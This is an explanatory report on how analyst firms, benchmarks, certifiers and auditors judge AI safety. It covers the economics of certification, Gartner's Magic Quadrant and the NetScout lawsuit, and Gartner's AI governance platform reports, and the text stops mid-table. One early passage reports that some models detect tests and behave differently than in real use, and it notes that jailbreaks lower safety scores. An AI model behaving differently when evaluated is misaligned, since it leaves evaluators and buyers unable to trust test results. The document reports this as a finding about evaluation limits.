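# How Industry Analysts, Rankings and Certificates Make AI Safety Claims Credible

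## Why buyers of AI rely on outsiders to judge safety

In third-party assessment of AI safety, outside bodies called intermediaries rank, grade, audit or certify AI systems and the companies that make them. Hospitals, banks, government departments and investors use these verdicts instead of running their own tests. Some intermediaries belong to old trades. Accountants have audited company books since the nineteenth century, and Gartner, the best-known of the industry analyst firms that sell research on technology vendors, dates from 1979. Others, such as the public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes, are only a few years old.

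Companies buying large business software were in a similar position long before AI, as Pollock and Williams describe in *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*. Such a purchase can cost millions of pounds, and buyers make one too rarely to get much practice. They find out how good the software is only after installing and using it. They also have to guess whether the vendor will survive and keep investing in the product. Managers used to ask people they knew, but as products multiplied that was no longer enough, and analyst firms began to collect customers' experiences and sell them.

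### Why safety is hard to see

The most obvious difficulty specific to AI is that dangerous failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison once in every 100,000 requests of a certain kind. A tester who sends 1,000 such requests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, but a service that handles ten million of them will fail about a hundred times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a much wider gap in practice, between test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models that answer billions a day.

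The same researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, offer a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to draw out the bad behaviour, even when it usually fails to, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to predict the risk across many more. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method is useful to a developer but less so to a buyer, because it assumes that test queries resemble real ones, and most of the experiments relied on the model's own output probabilities, which outsiders can seldom see.

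Tests can also miss common failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, calls the difference between test results and behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". In one experiment it describes, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Some models can now also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

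Better testing takes access, time and skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) looked at how outside evaluators work with the leading developers and found that most have only black-box access, meaning that they can send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. Few see the model's internal workings or training data. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for testing and often get only days, and a developer may update the model partway through, which can invalidate earlier results. Several of the paper's co-authors work for evaluation organisations that would gain from more auditing, so its findings call for some caution. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that auditors need more access, and closer contact with developers appears to help. Government institutes in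 Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, but a hospital's purchasing department cannot do such testing itself.

A developer selling a model knows what data went into it, what went wrong during development and how it did on internal tests, but may publish little of this. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping the model secure. Still, companies have been disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly measure of what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

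The safety of an AI system is often close to what economists call a credence good, something whose quality the buyer cannot check even after using it. A year without a visible accident may mean that the system is safe, or that nobody traced the harm back to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to tie to a particular design choice when a developer, an application builder, a deploying company and a user all contributed to the outcome. Public records help only a little. The AI Incident Database logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but its coverage leans toward English-language media and conspicuous cases.

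### Three kinds of safety claim

An "AI safety" judgment may apply to a model, a company or software for managing AI risk, and each requires different evidence.

A claim about a model concerns how it behaves. The AILuminate benchmark, for example, grades models on their responses to hazardous prompts, and several leading models have earned "Good" or "Very Good".

A claim about a company concerns how well it manages risk. One example is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The certifier checks that the organisation has the required processes and follows them, but does not test the models they produce.

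An AI governance product helps its user control AI risk, for instance by listing every AI system in use and recording who approved it. When an analyst firm names a vendor of such software a leader, as Gartner does in its Magic Quadrant charts, it is judging the vendor and its tool, not the customer's AI systems.

Claims that a company is careful, that a model is safe and that governance software works well don't imply one another. A company with careful procedures can release a model that fails in a way nobody foresaw. A model that refuses every dangerous request may come from a company whose poor security lets someone steal it. Governance software can keep complete and accurate records of an unsafe system.

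People still conflate these claims. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, observed that web users took privacy seals as a sign of good business practice in general, without knowing the rules behind them. A site could send its registrants hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the AI version, judging a whole system or organisation by one part of it. The same mistake is possible within a single kind of claim. Stanford HAI reports that every model tested on AILuminate performed worse on safety when testers used jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, so a good grade for ordinary use does not show how well a model would resist a determined attacker.

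### Who judges, and at whose expense

The main kinds of intermediary differ in how they earn their income and what they can examine. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind, though individual bodies vary.

| Intermediary | Who pays | Evidence it sees | What it risks by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry analyst firm | Subscribing buyers, and often the vendors too | Vendors' submissions, customers' accounts | Subscribers' trust |
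| Leaderboard or benchmark publisher | Sponsors, grants or investors, sometimes the developers | Model outputs, scored by users or by a fixed test | Its standing among researchers and developers |
| Certifier | The applicant | Policies, interviews, samples of records | Its accreditation and the worth of its seal |
| Auditor | The audited company; for AI evaluators, philanthropy as well | Non-public records, as far as the contract allows | Lawsuits or its licence, where the law provides for them |
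| Consultancy | The company it advises | Its client's internal files | Its reputation and the client's next contract |
| Scorecard publisher | Mostly donors | Mostly public documents | Credibility with the press and policymakers |

The last column is weaker than it looks, because someone has to discover the error first, while a harsh verdict hurts the intermediary immediately. Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier paid only when it issues a certificate is unlikely to write tough rules. Evaluators who charge nothing may still need the developer's goodwill to test its next model before release. Consultancies that also audit have a further conflict of interest. Before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was judging work it had helped design.

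Concern for their reputation often pushes certifiers to be accurate. But *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a theoretical paper, shows that this incentive can fail when sellers choose whether to seek certification. A reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but may deter bad ones, who also pay fees. Beyond some point, a monopoly certifier can earn more by being less accurate.

Economists use the bond-market term "issuer-pays" for an arrangement in which the rated or certified party pays its judge. The bond market also offers an unusually clean test of the arrangement's effect, because the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974 and then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with those Moody's gave the same bonds. When Moody's charged issuers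 and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise occurred only in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, which were those that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) makes a serious argument for the other side, using a model in which seller-paid certification reveals more than buyer-paid certification. When sellers pay, a missing certificate suggests a poor product, because a seller with a good one would have bought a certificate. When buyers pay, they pay most when they are least sure what they are getting, so the certifier profits from keeping them unsure. However, the model assumes that the certifier reports truthfully. The bond study gives reason to doubt that this assumption holds when the payer changes, so the case for seller-paid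 certification depends on something else keeping the certifier honest.

### Proxies and the response to them

Intermediaries do not observe safety directly, so they measure proxies for it. For example, they may check whether a company has a written incident policy rather than how often its AI causes harm, or how often a model refuses a list of test prompts rather than how often it refuses in general use. A proxy is useful as long as it correlates with the property it stands for.

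A safety score may stop reflecting safety once companies care about the score. This is an example of performativity, in which a measure changes what it describes because the people it measures adapt to it. Pollock and Williams argue that Gartner's charts reshape the technology market as well as describe it. Clients don't have to believe in the charts for this to happen. Those in the study joked that the charts might be flawed and used them anyway.

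Scoring developers on safety can make them safer, but it doesn't always. A developer that writes an incident policy to gain a point becomes safer only if it follows the policy, and it keeps the point either way.

### The arithmetic of a certificate

Companies also decide whether to be judged at all. Adverse selection occurs when the less trustworthy are more eager to obtain a signal of trust. The idea goes back to Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"*, whose main example was used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Certificates are supposed to fix this, but whether they do depends on how hard the test is and who takes it.

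In a hypothetical market of 1,000 AI products, 500 are safe and 500 are unsafe. A certifier passes 90% of the safe products it reviews and 60% of the unsafe ones. In the first case, every maker applies for certification. In the second, the makers of 30% of the safe products and 60% of the unsafe ones apply, perhaps because well-regarded companies feel less need for a seal.

| | Everyone applies | Unsafe makers are keener |
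|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants | 500 | 30% of 500 = 150 |
| Unsafe applicants | 500 | 60% of 500 = 300 |
| Safe products certified | 90% of 500 = 450 | 90% of 150 = 135 |
| Unsafe products certified | 60% of 500 = 300 | 60% of 300 = 180 |
| Safe share of certified products | 450 of 750 = 60% | 135 of 315 = 43% |
| Safe share of uncertified products | 50 of 250 = 20% | 365 of 685 = 53% |

When everyone applies, the certificate helps buyers, but less than the 90% figure suggests. A buyer who picks at random gets a safe product 50% of the time, and one who chooses only certified products gets a safe one 60% of the time. The improvement is small because 60% of unsafe products also pass, which puts 300 of them on the certified list.

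When unsafe makers are keener than safe ones to get certified, a buyer would be safer choosing an uncertified product, even though the test and the products have not changed. The buyer could not detect this problem from the certifier's overall pass rate, which is 75% in the first case and 70% in the second.

Edelman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A seal raises the chance that a product is safe only if safe products carry the seal more often than unsafe ones do:

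P(seal | safe) > P(seal | unsafe)

Each side of the inequality is the share of makers that apply multiplied by the share of those that pass. If everyone applies, the result is 0.90 for safe products and 0.60 for unsafe ones. In the second case, it is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 for safe products and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 for unsafe ones, so the inequality fails. Safe products are 1.5 times as likely to pass this certifier's test, so the seal becomes worthless when unsafe makers are 1.5 times as likely to apply, and misleading when that ratio is higher.

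If the certifier used a stricter test that passed only 10% of unsafe applicants, the second case would yield 135 safe certified products and 30 unsafe ones, so 82% of the list would be safe. The certifier would also issue 165 certificates instead of 315. If it earns a fee on each, the stricter test would cut that income by nearly half.

Edelman, who measured adverse selection among websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal, suggests two reasons why companies still pay for bad seals that buyers should learn to ignore. Some buyers learn slowly and judge a seal by its early, respectable holders. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them, the seal still brings in business. Both seem at least as likely with AI, where a failure may take years to come to light.

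### Four questions for any verdict

1. What does the intermediary measure? The answer should name the proxy and say whether it concerns a model, a company or a governance product.
2. Who pays? Fees count, and so do consulting contracts, sponsorship and access to unreleased models.
3. Can the assessed party adapt to the measure without becoming safer? The cheaper that is, the less a rising score means.
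4. What happens when the verdict is wrong? Someone has to be in a position to find the error, and the intermediary has to lose something when they do.

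## How Gartner's Magic Quadrant is made, and what the NetScout lawsuit revealed

The Magic Quadrant is a square chart on which Gartner places the vendors in one technology market. A vendor's height on the chart shows its "ability to execute", and its distance to the right shows its "completeness of vision", roughly how well it understands where the market is going. Leaders are at the top right and Niche Players at the bottom left. Challengers, at the top left, rate higher on execution than on vision, and Visionaries, at the bottom right, rate higher on vision than on execution.

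Gartner told Pollock and Williams that its analysts showed an early version of the Magic Quadrant at a company conference in 1986. By 2010 the firm was publishing nearly 150 of the charts, according to *Give me a two-by-two matrix and I will create the market* (Pollock and D'Adderio, 2012). Gartner scheduled one for AI governance platforms for June 2026. According to industry folklore, buyers invite only vendors rated as Leaders to bid. Gartner advises against this, saying that a Niche Player may suit a particular buyer better.

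### From a market to a published chart

Gartner first decides whether a market warrants a Magic Quadrant. The market must be established, distinct and viable, according to Gartner's *FAQ*, and Gartner covers many new or very mature markets in a different kind of report. Analysts must also persuade a research committee. One analyst told Pollock and D'Adderio that a proposal must show the market's size, its growth rate and how many clients are asking about it.

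The analysts then set inclusion criteria, such as a minimum market presence, certain product features or a level of customer interest. Vendors that fall short may be mentioned in the text but are not plotted on the chart. Gartner says exclusion does not mean a vendor is unviable or uncompetitive.

Vendors that qualify fill in a questionnaire. The marketing director of a vendor regularly ranked as a Leader told Pollock and Williams that its answers ran to about 50 pages and covered topics from product strategy to features and architecture. A former Gartner analyst who now advises vendors said that his clients spent 60 to 200 hours on a single quadrant. Rockhold writes in *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence*, a newsletter article for vendors, that the form has since become simpler. Rockhold expects relationships with analysts and customers to count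 for more as the paperwork shrinks.

Analysts also collect evidence from customers whom the vendor names as references, other customers, public sources and colleagues. They score each vendor and enter the scores in a standard spreadsheet, which plots each vendor as a dot. They give each criterion a high, standard or low weight, or "no rating", which removes it from the calculation. An analyst cannot easily move just one dot, because changing one score shifts the others as well. But analysts can rescale the axes to make the names readable when the dots bunch together, and vendors with nearly equal scores may then look far apart.

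A chart often has two authors, and other analysts in the same field review the draft. A "lead analyst" for each of the largest vendors also checks that vendor's dot and the accompanying text. Vendors see a draft as well, and can take complaints to an ombudsman. Gartner tightened these procedures partly because it feared lawsuits. One analyst told Pollock and D'Adderio that the charts had become more consistent but less useful. Ten years earlier, he said, analysts could change the weights sharply to reflect what customers were telling them, and the dots moved more from year to year.

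After publication, vendors that like their position can buy reprints to show to customers. Readership figures are public for one chart, from 2014, because a vendor on it sued Gartner. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court's *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020), 40,000 subscribers had access to the report and more than 4,000 of them viewed it. Vendors bought online reprints that drew about 18,700 views, as well as 2,000 paper copies. Some people will have looked more than once, but most readers probably got the chart from a company with a reason to show it to them.

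### What the fifteen criteria measure

Gartner publishes the names of its criteria, seven for the vertical axis and eight for the horizontal.

| Ability to execute | Completeness of vision |
|---|---|
| Product or service | Market understanding |
| Overall viability | Marketing strategy |
| Sales execution and pricing | Sales strategy |
| Market responsiveness | Offering (product) strategy |
| Marketing execution | Business model |
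| Customer experience | Vertical or industry strategy |
| Operations | Innovation |
| | Geographic strategy |

Going by their names, only two of the fifteen criteria are directly about the product, and one of those, offering strategy, is about plans for it. Eight are about markets and selling: market understanding, market responsiveness, pricing and sales execution, marketing execution, and the strategies for marketing, sales, industries and regions. Viability, operations and business model are about the company as a business. Customer experience and innovation are partly about the product. Analysts can give the product criterion a high weight, so the count alone isn't enough to tell how much the product matters in any one chart.

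The emphasis on the vendor is deliberate. Pollock and Williams heard a senior Gartner analyst tell a conference that competing packages now did much the same things and that buyers kept them for 15 years or more. He argued that choosing one was therefore more like choosing a partner, and that vision and ability to execute should make up about half of the decision. This is sensible advice for buyers worried about being stranded with abandoned software, but it is less help with safety, which appears in none of the fifteen criteria names. An analyst may consider safety when rating the product or customer experience, but a vendor can also rise on the chart by improving its sales strategy. Gartner compares the products themselves in a companion report, Critical Capabilities, according to its *FAQ* on that report.

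The weights matter as much as the scores. Suppose two vendors in a market have the same high score for ability to execute. Vision is judged on four criteria, each scored out of 5, and a vision score of 3 separates Challengers from Leaders.

| Vision criterion | Vendor A | Vendor B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market understanding | 4 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Offering strategy | 3 | 3 | 30% | 20% |
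| Innovation | 2 | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Geographic strategy | 4 | 2 | 10% | 10% |

With the first weights, A's vision score is 0.40 × 4 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 = 3.3, which makes it a Leader. B scores 2.9 and is a Challenger. With the second weights, A drops to 2.8 and B rises to 3.7, so they swap places even though the products and the analysts' scores are the same. A smaller change in the weights would also demote A. Moving ten percentage points of weight from market understanding to innovation lowers its score by 0.2, so a shift of just over 15 points is enough.

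Neither set of weights is wrong, because a buyer with offices in thirty countries should weight the criteria differently from one who wants the newest technology. Gartner lets clients adjust the weights and generate their own version of a chart, but the underlying scores are still Gartner's.

### The customers behind the dots

Much of what outsiders know about the customer evidence comes from fieldwork by Pollock and Williams. They were studying software vendors when an IT manager they knew, whom they call Sergio, subscribed to Gartner and gave them access to his email for a year. One of the researchers also went to industry conferences and talked to analysts, vendors and clients there. Their research gives an unusually close view of one market, largely through one customer, so it is better evidence of how influence works than of how often it works that way.

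The Gartner analyst covering Sergio's sector had a network of customers who told him by phone and at conferences how their vendors were doing. Gartner did not publish their names or say how much weight each opinion carried. The network also had gaps. The IT director of a large American organisation had been president of a user group for a vendor the researchers call SoftCo. He complained that the analyst was negative about SoftCo's new system but had never called him or visited his site.

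Sergio had bought SoftCo's software and wanted SoftCo to keep investing in it. SoftCo was then in the bottom left quadrant, and Gartner was watching three customers' projects, including his, to see whether SoftCo could deliver. He often reminded SoftCo of this, and it assigned highly competent staff to his project.

As the launch date approached, Sergio's team asked for a delay. He knew that the testing was inadequate, but he resisted because a delay would confirm Gartner's doubts about SoftCo's ability to execute. The project missed its date anyway, went live later with problems unresolved, and had to shut down for several days. Sergio didn't mention these problems to the analyst, telling him instead that the project was going "really well" and that he had put off the launch to allow thorough testing.

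Reference customers are among the people most likely to know about a failure, and Sergio's case shows why one might keep quiet about it. But his efforts had little effect. When he defended SoftCo to the analyst in person, the analyst replied that another customer was £2 million over budget before implementation had started. He added that SoftCo had 20 or 25 people developing its product for the sector, while some rivals had 150. On the next chart SoftCo's dot moved up slightly, but its rank stayed the same. Pollock and Williams take this as evidence that the placements draw on real knowledge. That seems right, at least where an analyst has several independent informants and one of them is candid.

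### Charts that change their markets

Pollock and Williams base their performativity argument on the sociologist Michel Callon, who holds that economic theories help create the markets they describe. Before Gartner drew its chart, they argue, vendors had no "ability to execute" that anyone could compare. Once the chart circulated, vendors began to describe themselves in its terms. A SoftCo executive agreed with Sergio that the company needed to move "North" and "East" on the chart.

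Sergio's behaviour also helps explain why people use a chart they distrust. He warned SoftCo that IT directors in the sector would know Gartner's comments, "though whether we would agree with them is something else!" He feared that a poor rating would make it harder for SoftCo's team in his sector to get funding for the product he depended on. He had to take the chart seriously because other people would act on it.

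Some vendors also try to change the chart. The former Gartner analyst who advises them told an audience that vendors could use what they learned about the criteria to shape their product plans, or try to persuade analysts to change the criteria. They might even get Gartner to create a new quadrant or retire an old one. He also suggested that a company that could not raise its own dot could try to lower a competitor's.

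A vendor with no place in Gartner's categories can lose business too. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) describes an English council that was buying a customer relationship management system and asked Gartner about the vendor it favoured. None of the analysts consulted had heard of the company, and Gartner advised that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The vendor replied that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another analyst then met the vendor, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the company's obscurity. By then the doubters on the buying team were gaining support, and the council soon dropped the vendor. This was advice to one client rather than a published chart, but buyers could draw the same inference when a vendor is missing from a Magic Quadrant.

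The chart's format influences how Gartner divides markets. Analysts told Pollock and D'Adderio that a good quadrant has between about 10 and 25 dots, because nobody can read a chart with a hundred, and clients see little reason to call Gartner for advice about one with five. In web analytics, the measurement of website traffic, the number of vendors fell from 68 to about six in roughly three years, and Gartner never managed to publish a quadrant while the number was right.

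The "social software" field had too many vendors, so Gartner split it into three markets: tools for use inside a company, tools for dealing with the public, and social features for managing customer relationships. For the third, analysts began with about 120 vendors and ended with 19. The markets overlapped, and a few vendors qualified for all three.

Readability was one reason for the split, but a Gartner analyst also explained it as a response to a maturing market with distinct segments, and software for a company's own staff does differ from software for its customers. It is hard to tell how much Gartner created these divisions and how much it recognised them early, because there is no comparable market without a chart. The interviews do show that analysts adjusted the entry criteria with the number of dots in mind, so a company just below the threshold may be missing for reasons unrelated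 to its product.

### NetScout's complaint

NetScout sells products for monitoring computer networks and had revenues of about $400 million in 2014. It agreed to take part in a new quadrant for its market but bought no consulting from Gartner. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court, the analysts who sold and provided Gartner's consulting also helped decide where vendors went on the chart. Gartner judged its analysts partly on the revenue they brought in.

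Internal Gartner emails showed that NetScout's reluctance to buy services had annoyed some staff. In January 2013 Jonah Kowall, a Gartner research vice president, wrote to Julie Dempster, Gartner's account executive for NetScout, that he did not understand why the company bought no advisory services when a quadrant might appear that year. In April he complained that NetScout did not work with Gartner the way its competitors did, and said consulting could help it strategically. In July Dempster wrote that an advisory day was "so key for us to gain exposure" and to win more business from NetScout.

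The most suggestive evidence came from four days in December 2013.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 December | Kowall sent colleagues a draft chart with NetScout among the Leaders. |
| 3 December | NetScout told Dempster that it would not take part in the advisory day. |
| 4 December | A new draft put NetScout on the line between Leaders and Challengers. |
| 5 December | Kowall "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control", and NetScout moved up but further left, deeper into the Challengers quadrant. |

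Several of Gartner's reviewers asked why NetScout was not a Leader. NetScout saw the draft in January and sent a detailed objection, but did not propose specific changes when Kowall asked for them. Its chief executive, Anil Singhal, threatened legal action and told the ombudsman that Gartner should either name NetScout the leading vendor or take it out of the report. Gartner published the report in March 2014 and ranked NetScout as a Challenger, a category it defined as former leaders "currently struggling to deal with new technical demands". Gartner also cautioned that NetScout offered only hardware-based products when demand for software was growing.

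NetScout sued Gartner for defamation and for violating Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices, alleging a "pay to play" scheme in which vendors bought consulting and got high ratings in return.

### What the court decided

Gartner won without a trial. The lower court held that calling NetScout a Challenger was an opinion, but that parts of the surrounding text stated or implied facts. NetScout lost on those parts because it had not shown that Gartner knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In January 2020 the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the result on the broader ground that everything Gartner had written about NetScout was opinion.

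The court considered whether readers would expect a judgment or a fact, how precise the language was, and whether anyone could prove the statements true or false. It reasoned that business customers know ratings are subjective. Gartner had chosen its own criteria and weights and had relied partly on customers' opinions. Phrases such as "limited ability to expand" were too vague to test. The court also took into account Gartner's statement in the report that it was giving opinions, but did not treat this as automatic protection.

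Gartner still uses that disclaimer. Its methodology document, *How Markets and Vendors Are Evaluated in Gartner Magic Quadrants* (Flewelling, Weaver and Black, 2024), describes the charts in its abstract as "rigorous, fact-based analysis", but a notice at the foot of the same web page tells readers not to take Gartner's publications as statements of fact.

NetScout also argued that Gartner had falsely advertised its research as objective and impartial. The court replied that such a claim, even if false, was about Gartner and so could not defame NetScout. It compared claims of this kind to puffery, the legal term for boasts too general for a reasonable customer to rely on. Gartner (2020) nevertheless announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". That overstates the ruling, because the judges found too little evidence that Gartner's claims of objectivity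 were false but did not find that they were true.

This protection probably extends to many safety ratings. The court cited a 2005 federal decision that treated an air charter company's safety rating as opinion because the rater had interpreted objective data subjectively. A vendor that thinks its rating is unfair will therefore struggle to win damages, and the rater has less to fear from a mistake. But the court noted that investors had got further by suing credit-rating agencies for fraud, and that a different plaintiff in a different context might fare differently. The ruling does not settle what would happen if a buyer relied on a rating the rater knew was biased.

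### Whether money buys a place

Gartner says that being a client affects neither a vendor's inclusion nor its position. NetScout tried to disprove this with numbers but failed. Its expert witness found a correlation between what vendors spent on consulting and where they ranked, but only by leaving out the two biggest spenders, both of which ranked about level with NetScout or below it. The expert pointed out that those two did better in other quadrants, but this did not persuade the court.

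The December emails are weaker evidence than they first appear. Almost every vendor lost ground as the analysts adjusted the weights, and NetScout's position relative to the others stayed fairly constant. None of the messages about the changes mentioned spending. The day after NetScout turned down the advisory day, Kowall, who had complained that it had not bought consulting, wrote that it should "technically" be a Leader or at least on the line. The court's account does not show that he knew of the refusal by then. Still, he had a financial reason to favour vendors that paid Gartner and the power to change the weights, and that kind of bias might not show up in writing.

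People who know the process describe a subtler kind of influence. A serving analyst told Pollock and D'Adderio that "you can't really rig it anymore", given all the reviews. The former analyst who coaches vendors told them to brief the analysts, ask them questions, find out their criteria and spend time with them socially, preferably over a meal. He did not suggest paying for a better dot. Another consultant said his firm found out what analysts did not know about a client and filled the gaps, and the client ended up in the top right quadrant. Both consultants sell this kind of help and have reason to exaggerate its effect, while the serving analyst has reason to play it down.

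A vendor can therefore buy analysts' attention. An advisory day gives its staff hours with analysts who may later score the company, and the staff can learn what the analysts value and correct their misunderstandings. Gartner also lists "vendor engagement" among the data it uses to decide which companies are relevant enough to include. Even if everyone acts honestly, when two products are equally good, the one whose maker can afford the advisory days and the 200 hours of preparation has a better chance of a high placement.

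A correlation between spending and rank would not prove that vendors buy their positions, since successful companies have more to spend on advice. The lack of a correlation in NetScout's market does not clear Gartner in general either, because a single chart has too few vendors to reveal a modest effect. A better test would follow the same vendors across many charts and years, and check whether their dots rise after they start buying consulting and fall after they stop. Jiang and colleagues could make a similar comparison for bond ratings because the date when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers was public. The dates and amounts of vendors' consulting payments are in Gartner's accounts. NetScout obtained the totals that other vendors had paid for consulting, but the trial court barred it from investigating their dealings with Gartner further.

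## Gartner's 2025 and 2026 verdicts on AI vendors and AI governance software

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026. *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a companion report that compares the products, followed a day later. Both cover the same 13 vendors, out of more than 100 that Gartner found marketing AI governance features.

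IBM took the highest and furthest-right position. ServiceNow and Truyo were the other Leaders, and Holistic AI was the only Challenger. OneTrust, which reproduces the chart on its website, was one of five Visionaries, with Airia, Credo AI, ModelOp and Monitaur. SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot were Niche Players.

The products are for organisations that use AI, such as a bank that has to produce records of its AI systems for regulators. A high placement for a product is not an endorsement of the customer's AI systems.

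### From market guide to Magic Quadrant

IDC assessed AI governance platforms in November 2023, and Forrester ranked them in the third quarter of 2025. Gartner followed on 4 November 2025 with a Market Guide, a type of report that describes a market and names representative vendors. According to *2025 Gartner® Market Guide to AI Governance Platforms*, a page where the vendor Monitaur offers the guide to prospective customers, Gartner defined the platforms as tools for keeping an organisation in line with policies, regulations and standards. It listed four mandatory features: an inventory of AI systems, risk management tied to regulation, automatic enforcement of policy while systems run, and interoperability with a company's other software.

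In February 2026, Gartner forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million that year and pass $1 billion by 2030. In Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), the analyst Lauren Kornutick called the platforms "essential" and told buyers to look for features including an inventory, runtime enforcement, data usage mapping, evidence collection and some measure of business value. All of these were among the capabilities that Gartner scored in June, and Kornutick was the first-named author of both the Market Guide and the Magic Quadrant.

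This is not improper, since an analyst who talks to buyers all year should know what they want. But the same small team defined the category, forecast its growth, advised companies to buy and then ranked the sellers. Vendors could see much of what would count toward the scores before they came out.

The forecast is hard to interpret. Trustible (2026), another vendor, quotes a different Gartner projection, in which the market grows by 67.5% a year from $65 million in 2024 to over $1.4 billion by 2030. At that rate it would be worth about $182 million in 2026, not $492 million. The two figures may cover different products. IT-Online, which reprinted the February interview, describes the $492 million as spending on "AI data governance", which may be a wider category. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* predicts $15.8 billion by 2030, more than ten times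 either Gartner figure, so the firms evidently disagree about what belongs in the market.

Vendors quote the numbers anyway. Holistic AI cites the $492 million and the growth to come as showing "why analyst-validated platforms are so important".

### The thirteen capabilities

Gartner publishes the names of the capabilities it scored, but its detailed definitions are in the full report. The grouping below therefore relies on the names and on public statements about them by Gartner and the vendors.

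| What the capability mainly does | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Records or documents | AI discovery and registry; compliance risk management; evidence collection; workflow and approvals; audit trail; AI usage reporting; data usage mapping |
| Acts on or watches a running system | Policy management and enforcement; dynamic risk scoring |
| Adds convenience or shows value | Interoperability; AI value tracking; business-friendly user experience; ease of implementation |

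A few of these capabilities could be classified differently. An approval workflow produces records, but it can also stop a bad project before launch. Dynamic risk scoring changes nothing unless a person or a program responds to the score. Policy enforcement is the clearest example of intervention. If a hospital forbids sending patient records to outside models, for example, a platform with runtime enforcement could block an AI agent that tries to send them.

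None of the 13 names refers to how the governed AI behaves, such as how often it gives dangerous advice or whether it resists jailbreaks. Even for enforcement, a score out of five does not show what share of forbidden actions the platform blocks, which a buyer would want to know.

Gartner puts tools that test AI outputs in a separate market, "AI evaluation and observability platforms". *AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* describes them as checking outputs against expectations for performance, fairness and accuracy. The *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (2026) is for software engineering leaders, while the governance reports are for AI governance leaders. A company could therefore buy a highly rated governance platform and still have no test of what its AI does.

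Some vendors make the same distinction. Trustible's co-founder Andrew Gamino-Cheong said the governance challenge "isn't about monitoring models in production" but about deciding which AI to deploy and with what oversight. Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* assigns defence against jailbreaks to a different discipline, AI security. Gartner separates governance from security less clearly, because AI security is one of the four use cases for which it scored governance platforms. The others are risk and compliance, governance operations, and the governance of AI agents.

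The use-case scores also differ from the Magic Quadrant placements. Holistic AI ranked first for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5, although it was not a Leader. Airia, a Visionary, ranked first for AI security. We would expect this if the quadrant mostly measures companies and the companion report measures products. A buyer who has seen only the quadrant may overlook the product that scored best for their use case.

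### The 3.4-times claim

In the February interview, Gartner cited its survey of 360 organisations from the second quarter of 2025, which found that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness in AI governance" than those without. Gartner did not define high effectiveness in the interview or say who had judged it.

An earlier release (Gartner, 2025) gives more detail about what appears to be the same survey. In May and June 2025, Gartner surveyed 360 respondents from organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific, across all industries except IT software. For that release, Gartner looked at the business value that respondents reported from generative AI. If they also rated their own governance, some will have been judging a platform they had chosen.

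The word "likely" may also mislead. The chart in the November release gives its multiples as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.4 gives 0.85, which is a 46% chance, or 2.3 times the original 20%. If the platform figure is also an odds ratio, the difference between users and non-users is smaller than it sounds.

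A more serious problem is that well-governed companies may buy more governance software. In the invented example below, 120 of the 360 organisations already have a strong governance programme, with its own staff and budget, and the other 240 do not. The platform makes no difference in this example. With or without it, 70% of strong programmes and 10% of weak ones are highly effective.

| | Strong programme | Weak programme | All organisations |
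|---|---|---|---|
| Has a platform | 70 of 100 highly effective | 4 of 40 | 74 of 140 = 52.9% |
| Has no platform | 14 of 20 highly effective | 20 of 200 | 34 of 220 = 15.5% |

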